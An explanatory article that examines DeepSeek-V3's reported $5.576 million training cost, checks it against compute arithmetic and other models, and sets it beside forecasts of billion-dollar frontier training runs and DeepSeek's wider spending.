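# DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost and the forecasts of ever-costlier AI training

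## What did DeepSeek announce, and what was training expected to cost?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million in rented chip time. American developers had spent tens of millions of dollars or more on comparable models, and forecasters expected a single training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a second model, R1, built from V3. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, fell 17% in a day. People have argued ever since about what DeepSeek's figure means for the forecasts.

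### From text to dollars

Every language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine what text it produces from a given input. A training run is one continuous process of fitting those numbers to data on a cluster of chips. V3 went through the usual stages of training, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. At each point in a huge body of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. A short additional stage then increased the length of text the model can process at once.

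A pretrained model can only continue a text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pretraining took more than 90% of V3's chip time, and post-training took a very small share.

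Developers measure chip time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a GPU, or graphics processing unit) running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which used about 49,000 GPU-hours per full day. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure is a final-run cost, calculated by multiplying the total GPU-hours by an hourly rental price per chip. It covers only the chip time that went into the released model.

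Behind the hours lies a quantity of arithmetic. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A standard rule of thumb ties the size of a run to its price in three steps:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use for each token × number of tokens
- GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600)
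- cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run uses, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, would do 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. A run of 1.44 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then take a million GPU-hours and cost $2 million at $2 an hour.

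A developer can therefore reduce the cost in several ways, and the first line matters a good deal for V3 because the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its pretraining needed roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would have needed eighteen times as much computation.

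Rental rates are only one way to price chip hours. Most of the largest developers own their chips or have private deals for them, so *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value the hardware lost while each training run was using it, plus electricity. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average. The paper's method puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. Buying the hardware for it cost about $800 million, twenty times as much, so DeepSeek's rental-based figure is not comparable with a rival's spending on hardware.

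### A hedge fund's research group

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that picks its investments by computer. According to Baptista's Reuters profile, *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, the fund had used AI models to build a portfolio of 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). In 2023 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) and create an independent research group for the purpose. That group became DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng, who founded High-Flyer and holds 99% of its voting rights.

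In 2021 the fund completed a cluster of around 10,000 Nvidia A100s for 1 billion yuan (some $138 million), a year before the United States banned exports of that chip to China. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. The hedge fund was still financing DeepSeek when V3 came out. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it closed a round of over $7 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. A second round, of nearly $16 billion, followed in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

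DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024. The announcement opened with the model's speed, and the training cost was in the technical report. Specialists noticed the cost straight away. In his blog post *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, the programmer Simon Willison called it "by far the most interesting detail" and concluded that a developer could now train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. The cost drew wider attention only when DeepSeek released its next model.

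DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 and presented it as the equal of o1, a model from OpenAI. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek did not train R1 from nothing. Its researchers started from the pretrained V3 and added much more reinforcement learning than V3 itself had received, by a method they set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct and in the required format. The training program then gave each answer a score relative to its group:

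advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers that scored above the group's average became more likely, and those that scored below it became less likely. Nobody had to write worked solutions for the model to imitate, which is part of why the stage was cheap. The average accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning to make R1.

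The R1 paper of January 2025 gave no training cost. DeepSeek first published one in September 2025, in a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The figure was $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each, and covers only the training DeepSeek added to V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* counts it in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

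People who said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had matched o1 with R1 for under $6 million were quoting the training cost of V3, an earlier model. The figure was still roughly right for the final training of R1, both stages together, since R1's own stage would have added only about 5%. The confusion misled people more about timing, because investors who took the cost as news about R1 were reacting to a figure that had been public for a month. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) dates the main movement of share prices to between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after the first data on R1's adoption and analyses by outsiders had circulated.

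### The forecasts of 2024

The best-documented forecast of the time came from Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI and at Stanford University. They estimated the final-run cost of 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. Training runs meant to produce models of this class are known as frontier runs. The researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of cost against date and found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Individual models scatter widely around the line, and the date accounts for 58% of the variation.

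Cottier and colleagues forecast training costs by extending the trend of 2.4-fold annual growth from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to the start of 2027. Over those roughly 3.8 years, the cost would grow to $40 million × 2.4<sup>3.8</sup>, or $1.1 billion, which they gave as about $1 billion. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval would give roughly $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. The forecast is an extrapolation, and they did not argue that developers would want to pay such sums. They wrote that whether the money would be well spent depended on how profitable the resulting models were.

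Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected far larger sums, and sooner. In a 2024 interview, he put the cost of current models at about $100 million each, give or take a factor of two or three, and the next ones nearer $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. In June of that year, he appeared on In Good Company, a podcast from the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In that episode, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), he said that some models already in training cost "more like a billion", and that runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion would come in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*.

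The costs in these remarks are well above the Epoch trend, which implies about $190 million for the most expensive training run at the end of 2024 and a hundredth of Amodei's upper figure at the start of 2027. Amodei could see his company's plans, which outsiders could not, but he also needed investors to finance them, which gave him a reason to present enormous budgets as normal. His numbers are perhaps best read as one leading developer's spending plans, stated in powers of ten.

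### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Both forecasts are about the cost of the year's most expensive training run. DeepSeek's figure is what a developer had to pay in late 2024 to get close to a level of capability that others had already reached. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time, even though the cost of frontier runs had been rising for years.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Amodei published shortly after Nvidia's fall, explains how the two fit together. He wrote that more training gives steadily better results. In his made-up numbers, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and better chips reduce the cost of reaching each level, so after a twofold improvement, $5 million buys the 40% that used to cost $10 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements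 were cutting the cost of a given capability by a factor of about four each year.

The following illustration compares his guess with the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, with both starting from a $100 million model.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of that year's frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $240 million |
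| 2 | $6.3 million | $576 million |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $1.4 billion |

In the second year, one company could truthfully announce a $6 million model as good as the $100 million model of two years earlier, while another was spending almost $600 million on a single run. The fourfold rate is an estimate by someone with a stake in the argument, but the first column can fall steadily while the second rises steadily, whatever the exact rates.

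A developer whose methods become four times as efficient can match its old model's capability for a quarter of the money, or it can spend the same budget, or a bigger one, on a better model. DeepSeek's announcement was evidence about the cost of reaching a given capability, and people disagreed about what it implied for the cost of the largest training runs. Some concluded that developers no longer needed billion-dollar runs and that the forecasts had failed. In ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending*, for example, the journalist Ross Kelly wrote that Amodei's $100 billion projection appeared "completely shot down". Others, including Amodei, concluded that developers would put every saving into more capable models and that the largest runs would keep getting more expensive.

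## How was the $5.576 million calculated, and is it believable?

DeepSeek priced each GPU-hour of V3's final run at $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the total down by stage of training.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension (longer texts) | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

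The pretraining row's 2,664,000 GPU-hours is exactly the product of two rounded numbers: 14.8 trillion tokens and the 180,000 GPU-hours (3.7 days) that DeepSeek says its cluster needed per trillion. The engineers therefore seem to have calculated the hours from the cluster's speed instead of taking them from a log. If so, the total may leave out time when the chips stood idle after a hardware fault. At the stated speed, 2,048 chips would have finished pretraining in 54 days.

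Context extension consisted of 2,000 training steps on about 63 million tokens each, or 126 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the pretraining text, but it added more than 4% to the GPU hours. Each token took more computation because the texts were up to 32 times as long as before, and the model has to relate each token to the ones that precede it. The full cluster could have done post-training in two and a half hours.

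### The price of an hour

DeepSeek says the $2 is an assumed hourly rental price for an H800. The company trained V3 on its own cluster, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the network its engineers designed and installed to connect the chips. The dollar figure is therefore notional. It is roughly what another developer would have paid to rent the same chips for the same number of hours, and it rises or falls in proportion to the assumed price.

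| Assumed price per GPU-hour | Final-run cost of V3 |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.8 million |
| $1.50 | $4.2 million |
| $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| $3.00 | $8.4 million |

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3's training took about 2.5 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million, which implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. Its estimate of the hours is within about 10% of DeepSeek's, so most of the gap in dollars comes from the lower price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the open model Olmo 3.1 at 1.376 million GPU-hours and about $2.75 million. That is about $2 per GPU-hour, the same price DeepSeek used, for the similar H100 chip.

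Two dollars per GPU-hour is a reasonable price, then, and the exact price matters less than the number of hours. At the reported number of hours, V3's final run would have cost $50 million only if each GPU-hour had cost almost $18. Anyone who thinks the final run really cost tens of millions has to believe that DeepSeek misreported the hours.

### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

Outsiders can test the hours with the rule of thumb for training costs, by solving it for utilisation. Epoch AI published such a check in January 2025, after some people had accused DeepSeek of understating its costs. For pretraining, it goes as follows:

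- arithmetic needed: 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- chip time: 2,664,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> GPU-seconds
- speed achieved: 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 9.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second on each chip
- utilisation: 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> (the assumed peak speed) ≈ 23%

If DeepSeek had reported far too few hours, the calculation would give an impossibly high utilisation. Even at 100% of the assumed peak, pretraining would have taken about 610,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported more than four times as many. A final-run cost of $50 million is also hard to believe. At $2 an hour, it would mean 25 million GPU-hours, nine times the reported number. Utilisation would then have been under 3%, and the 2,048 chips would have needed almost 17 months.

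Another model's training supports the same conclusion. *Buy versus Build an LLM* also lists Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as V3, in roughly 6 million GPU-hours on H200s, which are the same generation of chip as the H800. Apertus needed about 1.9 times as much arithmetic as V3 and took about 2.25 times as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek therefore got perhaps a sixth more arithmetic out of each GPU-hour, which is good but not suspicious.

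Some of the disbelief came from V3's quality. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored well below V3 on benchmarks, so people doubted that 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could have been enough to train V3. Epoch AI attributed the difference to design improvements that the Llama model lacked, and possibly to better data.

### Was the run actually expensive?

Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's numbers were, if anything, high for a model of this design, because a utilisation of 23% is unimpressive.

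The probable reason is the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces arithmetic but forces the chips to exchange a lot of data. V3 has 256 small subnetworks, called experts, in each of 58 layers, and it sends each token to eight of them. Most of those experts are on other chips. For each token, in each layer, the cluster has to deliver a list of 7,168 numbers, two bytes each, to eight places. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10<sup>20</sup> bytes. If all of it travelled over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, sending it would take more than 11 days. The results then have to travel back, and the whole exchange is repeated when the training program calculates the corrections. Epoch AI estimated that communication alone could easily have exceeded the 55 days that pretraining took if DeepSeek's engineers had not found ways to reduce it and to run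 much of it at the same time as the arithmetic.

The peak speed in the last line of the check also affects how wasteful the run looks. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which a chip can in theory process twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit ones. Epoch AI used the 8-bit peak and assumed that the chips were the PCIe version of the H800, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. Four months later Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, described them as the faster SXM version. Their measurements imply a 16-bit peak of about 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and so an 8-bit peak of about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

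The amount of arithmetic can also be adjusted, because the rule of six operations per parameter leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues put the full requirement at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Peak speed assumed | Utilisation by the simple rule | Utilisation with all arithmetic |
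|---|---|---|
| PCIe chip, 8-bit (Epoch AI) | 23% | 26% |
| SXM chip, 8-bit | 17% | 20% |
| SXM chip, 16-bit (DeepSeek) | 35% | 39% |

The same run can therefore look poor at 17% or respectable at 39%, depending on the measure. Neither measure is quite fair, because DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision and could not have reached the 8-bit peak even in principle. But the number of hours is equally plausible in every row. Correcting the chip type makes the run look slightly more expensive for its design than Epoch AI had thought.

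DeepSeek's own documents also agree with each other. The December 2024 technical report gives the number of tokens in each training step, and Zhao and colleagues reported in May 2025 that a step took 19.9 seconds. Together these figures give 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the throughput that Zhao and colleagues list. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. DeepSeek could have invented figures this consistent, but doing so would have taken some detailed planning.

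### What outsiders can and cannot verify

DeepSeek published V3's parameters for anyone to download, so the model's size is not in doubt. Epoch AI used the model's configuration file to count the parameters in the experts: 58 layers × 256 experts × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168, or just over 650 billion. The rest of the model has about 17 billion. Each token uses those 17 billion plus eight of the 256 experts in each layer, which add about 20 billion. The total is the 37 billion in the first line of the check.

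Neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours can be checked against the published files. This is a weakness of the utilisation check, which tests the hours against the tokens, because both figures come from DeepSeek. If the company had reported half the true number of each, the utilisation would still come out at 23%, but the actual run would have used about 30 trillion tokens and cost around $11 million.

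Epoch AI found the remaining figure, 14.8 trillion training tokens, in line with other models of this scale. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* compares it with the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which would suggest 13.4 trillion for V3. This comparison is weak support because the rule comes from experiments on models that, unlike V3, use all their parameters for every token.

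The time available for training sets a looser limit. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining data runs to July 2024, and it released the model on 26 December. If the run began only after the data were complete, 2,048 chips could have supplied at most about 7.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $14.5 million at $2 an hour. This limit relies on DeepSeek's stated cluster size, and the run could have started earlier, since developers can add newer data to a run already in progress. Still, it is another reason to think that if DeepSeek understated the cost, it did so by a factor of two or three at most.

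DeepSeek may have had a motive to mislead people about its chips. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained large volumes of Nvidia's H100, which it could not legally buy, according to CTV News. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s, which it had acquired lawfully. The dispute matters little for the cost of the final run, because the same training on H100s would have taken a similar number of hours, or fewer. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips and slower very high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly need.

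Outsiders also cannot check how many times DeepSeek attempted the full training run. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat the work. Zhao and colleagues explain that the engineers tried each new technique on smaller models, adjusted it briefly at large scale and then combined everything in a single full run. An abandoned earlier run would not make the $5.576 million false, because DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

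Many of the doubts in January 2025 were about that definition. Fortune (2025) quoted one sceptic who put little trust in what Chinese companies say. But in the same article, Gavin Baker, an investor at the Boston hedge fund Atreides Management, called it wildly misleading to give $6 million as R1's cost, citing DeepSeek's own sentence about the excluded costs. He objected to how people used the number, and his argument applies even if the number is correct.

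Amodei also accepted the $6 million figure at face value, in a footnote to his essay on export controls. He added that nobody outside DeepSeek could be completely sure of it, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens used to train it. He objected to the comparison with American costs and to confusing the cost of one model with a company's whole research budget. Amodei ran a competitor, so he knew what such runs cost and had good reason to challenge a figure that made his own company look wasteful. His acceptance is therefore some evidence that the figure is believable.

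On balance, the figure is believable as the cost of the final training run. The reported GPU hours fit the model's design and other developers' experience. If the run had really cost tens of millions of dollars, other numbers would have to be very strange.

### What did R1 add?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a training cost, outsiders had to estimate one. Amodei guessed only that producing R1 from V3 had been "very cheap". Epoch AI worked it out from the amount of text the model had to write during reinforcement learning:

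FLOP ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 37 billion × 8

The usual factor of 6 becomes 8 because V3's design requires more computation to generate long answers. Epoch AI took 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from the charts in DeepSeek's January paper. The paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per batch and 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the largest uncertainty in its estimate. The result was 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly a fifth of the computation used to pretrain V3, or about $1 million at a similar utilisation. R1 also needed a further round of reinforcement learning, which would raise the cost, but the batches might have been smaller than assumed, which would lower it. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole process and thought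 it equally likely to be too high or too low.

The estimate was more than three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed. That figure appeared in the supplementary information to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper breaks it down by stage.

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
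|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the first version | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Press accounts obscured this breakdown. The Reuters report carried by CTV News gave the $294,000 total and described the training as 80 hours on 512 chips. But at $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $82,000, little more than a quarter of the total, and covers only the last row of the breakdown. Most of the money went on R1-Zero. The total also excludes some costs, including preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

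The revised paper also shows where Epoch AI's estimate went wrong. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million answers in total. Epoch AI had assumed about 524 million, roughly a hundred times as many. Yet its cost estimate for that stage was only about five times too high, so the chips must have done far less arithmetic per hour than in pretraining. If the answers were 4,000 tokens long, utilisation was about 1% of the peak that Epoch AI had used, and even at 10,000 tokens it would be only about 3%. Epoch AI had dismissed 5% as unrealistically low, so its overestimate of utilisation largely offset its overestimate of the number of answers.

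Such low utilisation is plausible for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the chips process long stretches of existing text at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers one token at a time, and Zhao and colleagues note that the chips then spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The disclosed cost also fits what another developer reported for similar work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours and $0.53 million. That is less than twice R1's total. MiniMax-M1 has fewer parameters overall than R1 but uses 46 billion for each token, about a quarter more than R1.

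The V3 and R1 figures add up to about $5.9 million, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that estimates for V3 alone ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The final run cannot plausibly account for that much, so these estimates must include other spending, such as hardware, staff and earlier experiments.

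## What does the figure leave out, and what did DeepSeek spend in all?

DeepSeek itself disclosed the main limit of its $5.576 million figure. Directly after giving the figure, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers train two versions of a model, usually a small one, that differ in a single feature, and they keep the feature if it helps. DeepSeek ran such experiments on V3's 8-bit arithmetic, its method of spreading tokens evenly over the experts, and training the model to predict more than one token ahead.

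The excluded research also includes work done for earlier models. V3 took its version of mixture of experts from DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024, along with multi-head latent attention, a technique that compresses what the model has to store about the text so far. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a whole team spent several months developing that technique. How much of the team's work to count in V3's cost is a matter of choice, since V2 had already used the technique and later models could use it again.

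The figure also leaves out a cost of post-training. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case a model from its own R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training can hardly include training that model, since R1 took 147,000.

The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning data. In principle it does include hardware, because the rent of $2 an hour covers V3's share of the owner's spending on chips, building and electricity. Adding the purchase price of the cluster would therefore count the chips twice.

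### What the experiments cost

Nathan Lambert, who worked on open language models at the research institute Ai2, gave an early estimate in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He thought the pretraining experiments left out of the figure had probably used two to four times as much compute as the reported run.

Lambert reasoned from how such laboratories usually work. Their researchers try ideas on small models and use scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from the results of small ones, so that they seldom waste a full-sized run. This takes thousands of training runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. Post-training also takes many attempts. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe for Tülu 3, and a count like DeepSeek's would include only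 the last of them.

By the rule of thumb for training costs, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which would have cost about $200 at V3's pretraining price per FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens needs 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or almost $70,000. Lambert's range for the experiments is $11 million to $22 million, enough for roughly 160 to 330 of the larger ones or a great many small ones. With the final run added, V3 would have cost $17 million to $28 million in chip time. Lambert's range is an expert's guess based on experience elsewhere, made without data on DeepSeek's own experiments.

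Other developers' finances provide a check. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

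| Company and period | Compute spending on R&D | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the share listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's FLOP, assuming roughly 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They matched each period's spending with the models released about three months later, because developers pay for a model's research well before its release.

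The OpenAI row comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI and is less certain than its decimal point suggests. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research amount spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Final runs would make up about 12% of the total without the doubling, and about 8% if the period were three years. Spending on the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 chips over 90 to 165 days.

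MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Denain and Wu get 12.2% when they leave out the Hailuo models, but that is too low because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's total omits research on the company's own hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. The exact percentages may well be wrong, but final runs took a minority of the money at OpenAI and also at MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent less than a twentieth as much.

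If V3's final run made up the same share of its development as at these companies, DeepSeek's chip time for V3 would have cost about $25 million (at MiniMax's share), $45 million (at Z.ai's) or $58 million (at OpenAI's). These estimates are higher than Lambert's partly because a company's total includes research that never led to a released model, so they probably overstate the cost of developing any single model.

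Wages are an additional cost. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert estimated that they easily cost more than $10 million a year. But $10 million would be only about $72,000 each, which looks low for a company that, according to Patel and colleagues, allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If they instead averaged a round $200,000, they would cost about $28 million a year. Developing V3 therefore cost perhaps $30 million to $90 million, or roughly five to fifteen times as much as the final run.

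### What the whole company spent

Lambert also estimated that a year of operations at DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. He started from outside estimates that the company had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100 chips. He thought a large fleet of chips would probably cost over $1 billion, based on a market price of $30,000 for an H100, and that electricity for a cluster of 10,000 or more chips would exceed $10 million a year. He concluded that compute alone cost DeepSeek at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He acknowledged that he did not know whether the company owned or rented its chips, or what it costs to run a business in China.

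At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the capital expenditure on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were more confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The breakdown in heise's *DeepSeek* also lists 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under the export rules, and 10,000 older A100s, for a total of about 60,000 chips.

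Outsiders cannot check this inventory. SemiAnalysis, which sells its research on chip supply, did not disclose its sources and introduced the main numbers with "we believe". Patel and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two used them for trading, answering users' requests, research and training. Some of the $1.6 billion therefore paid for trading rather than AI.

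Figures from DeepSeek's accounts became public in August 2026, when The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. A Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), gives a net loss of 935 million yuan for 2025 and spending of about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including rented servers and purchased chips and other equipment. At that year's average rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the loss was about $130 million and the infrastructure spending about $167 million. Revenue was only some 48 million yuan, so unless DeepSeek had other substantial income, its expenses for the year were about 980 million yuan, or $136 million.

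Those expenses are hard to reconcile with the fleet SemiAnalysis described. If the servers last four years and the $944 million in operating costs covers the same period, depreciation and operation would cost about $636 million a year, more than four times the total expenses DeepSeek recorded in 2025. Either High-Flyer carried most of the hardware on its own books or the fleet was smaller than SemiAnalysis believed. If High-Flyer paid for the chips, Lambert's $500 million estimate could also be right for the two businesses together but far too high for DeepSeek alone.

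One later estimate is closer to Lambert's. In Tech Buzz China's 2026 article *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, a person close to DeepSeek put its spending at $300 million to $500 million a year and the cost of a frontier training run at tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek had grown by then, so these figures do not establish how much it spent while developing V3.

The following table lists the levels in order. The ranges below the first row are rough, and most depend on assumptions about how DeepSeek resembles other companies.

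| Type of cost | What it contains | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost | Chip time for V3's pretraining, context extension and post-training | $5.6 million |
| Development cost, chip time only | The final run plus experiments and abandoned attempts | $17 million to $58 million |
| Development cost with staff | The same plus about a year of researchers' wages | $30 million to $90 million |
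| Company spend | All models, research, staff and service to users | $140 million to $500 million a year |

Capital expenditure is not directly comparable to these costs, because a server bought in one year is used for many models in later years. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure but recorded a net loss of only 715 million yuan, presumably because its accountants spread the price of equipment over the years of its use.

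### Two opposite mistakes

People misused these numbers in both directions. Some compared the cost of V3's final training run with an American company's whole budget. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies around $17 billion for 2025. That is about three thousand times $5.6 million, but the ratio exaggerates the difference between the companies because OpenAI's budget pays for every experiment and every model, and for answering users' requests.

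The corresponding figure for DeepSeek is the $167 million it spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. OpenAI's compute budget was about a hundred times as large, so the gap is enormous even without a mismatched comparison. This comparison is still imperfect, since DeepSeek could also use hardware from earlier years and perhaps High-Flyer's. But $167 million is plausible for a Chinese developer of the time, since MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million.

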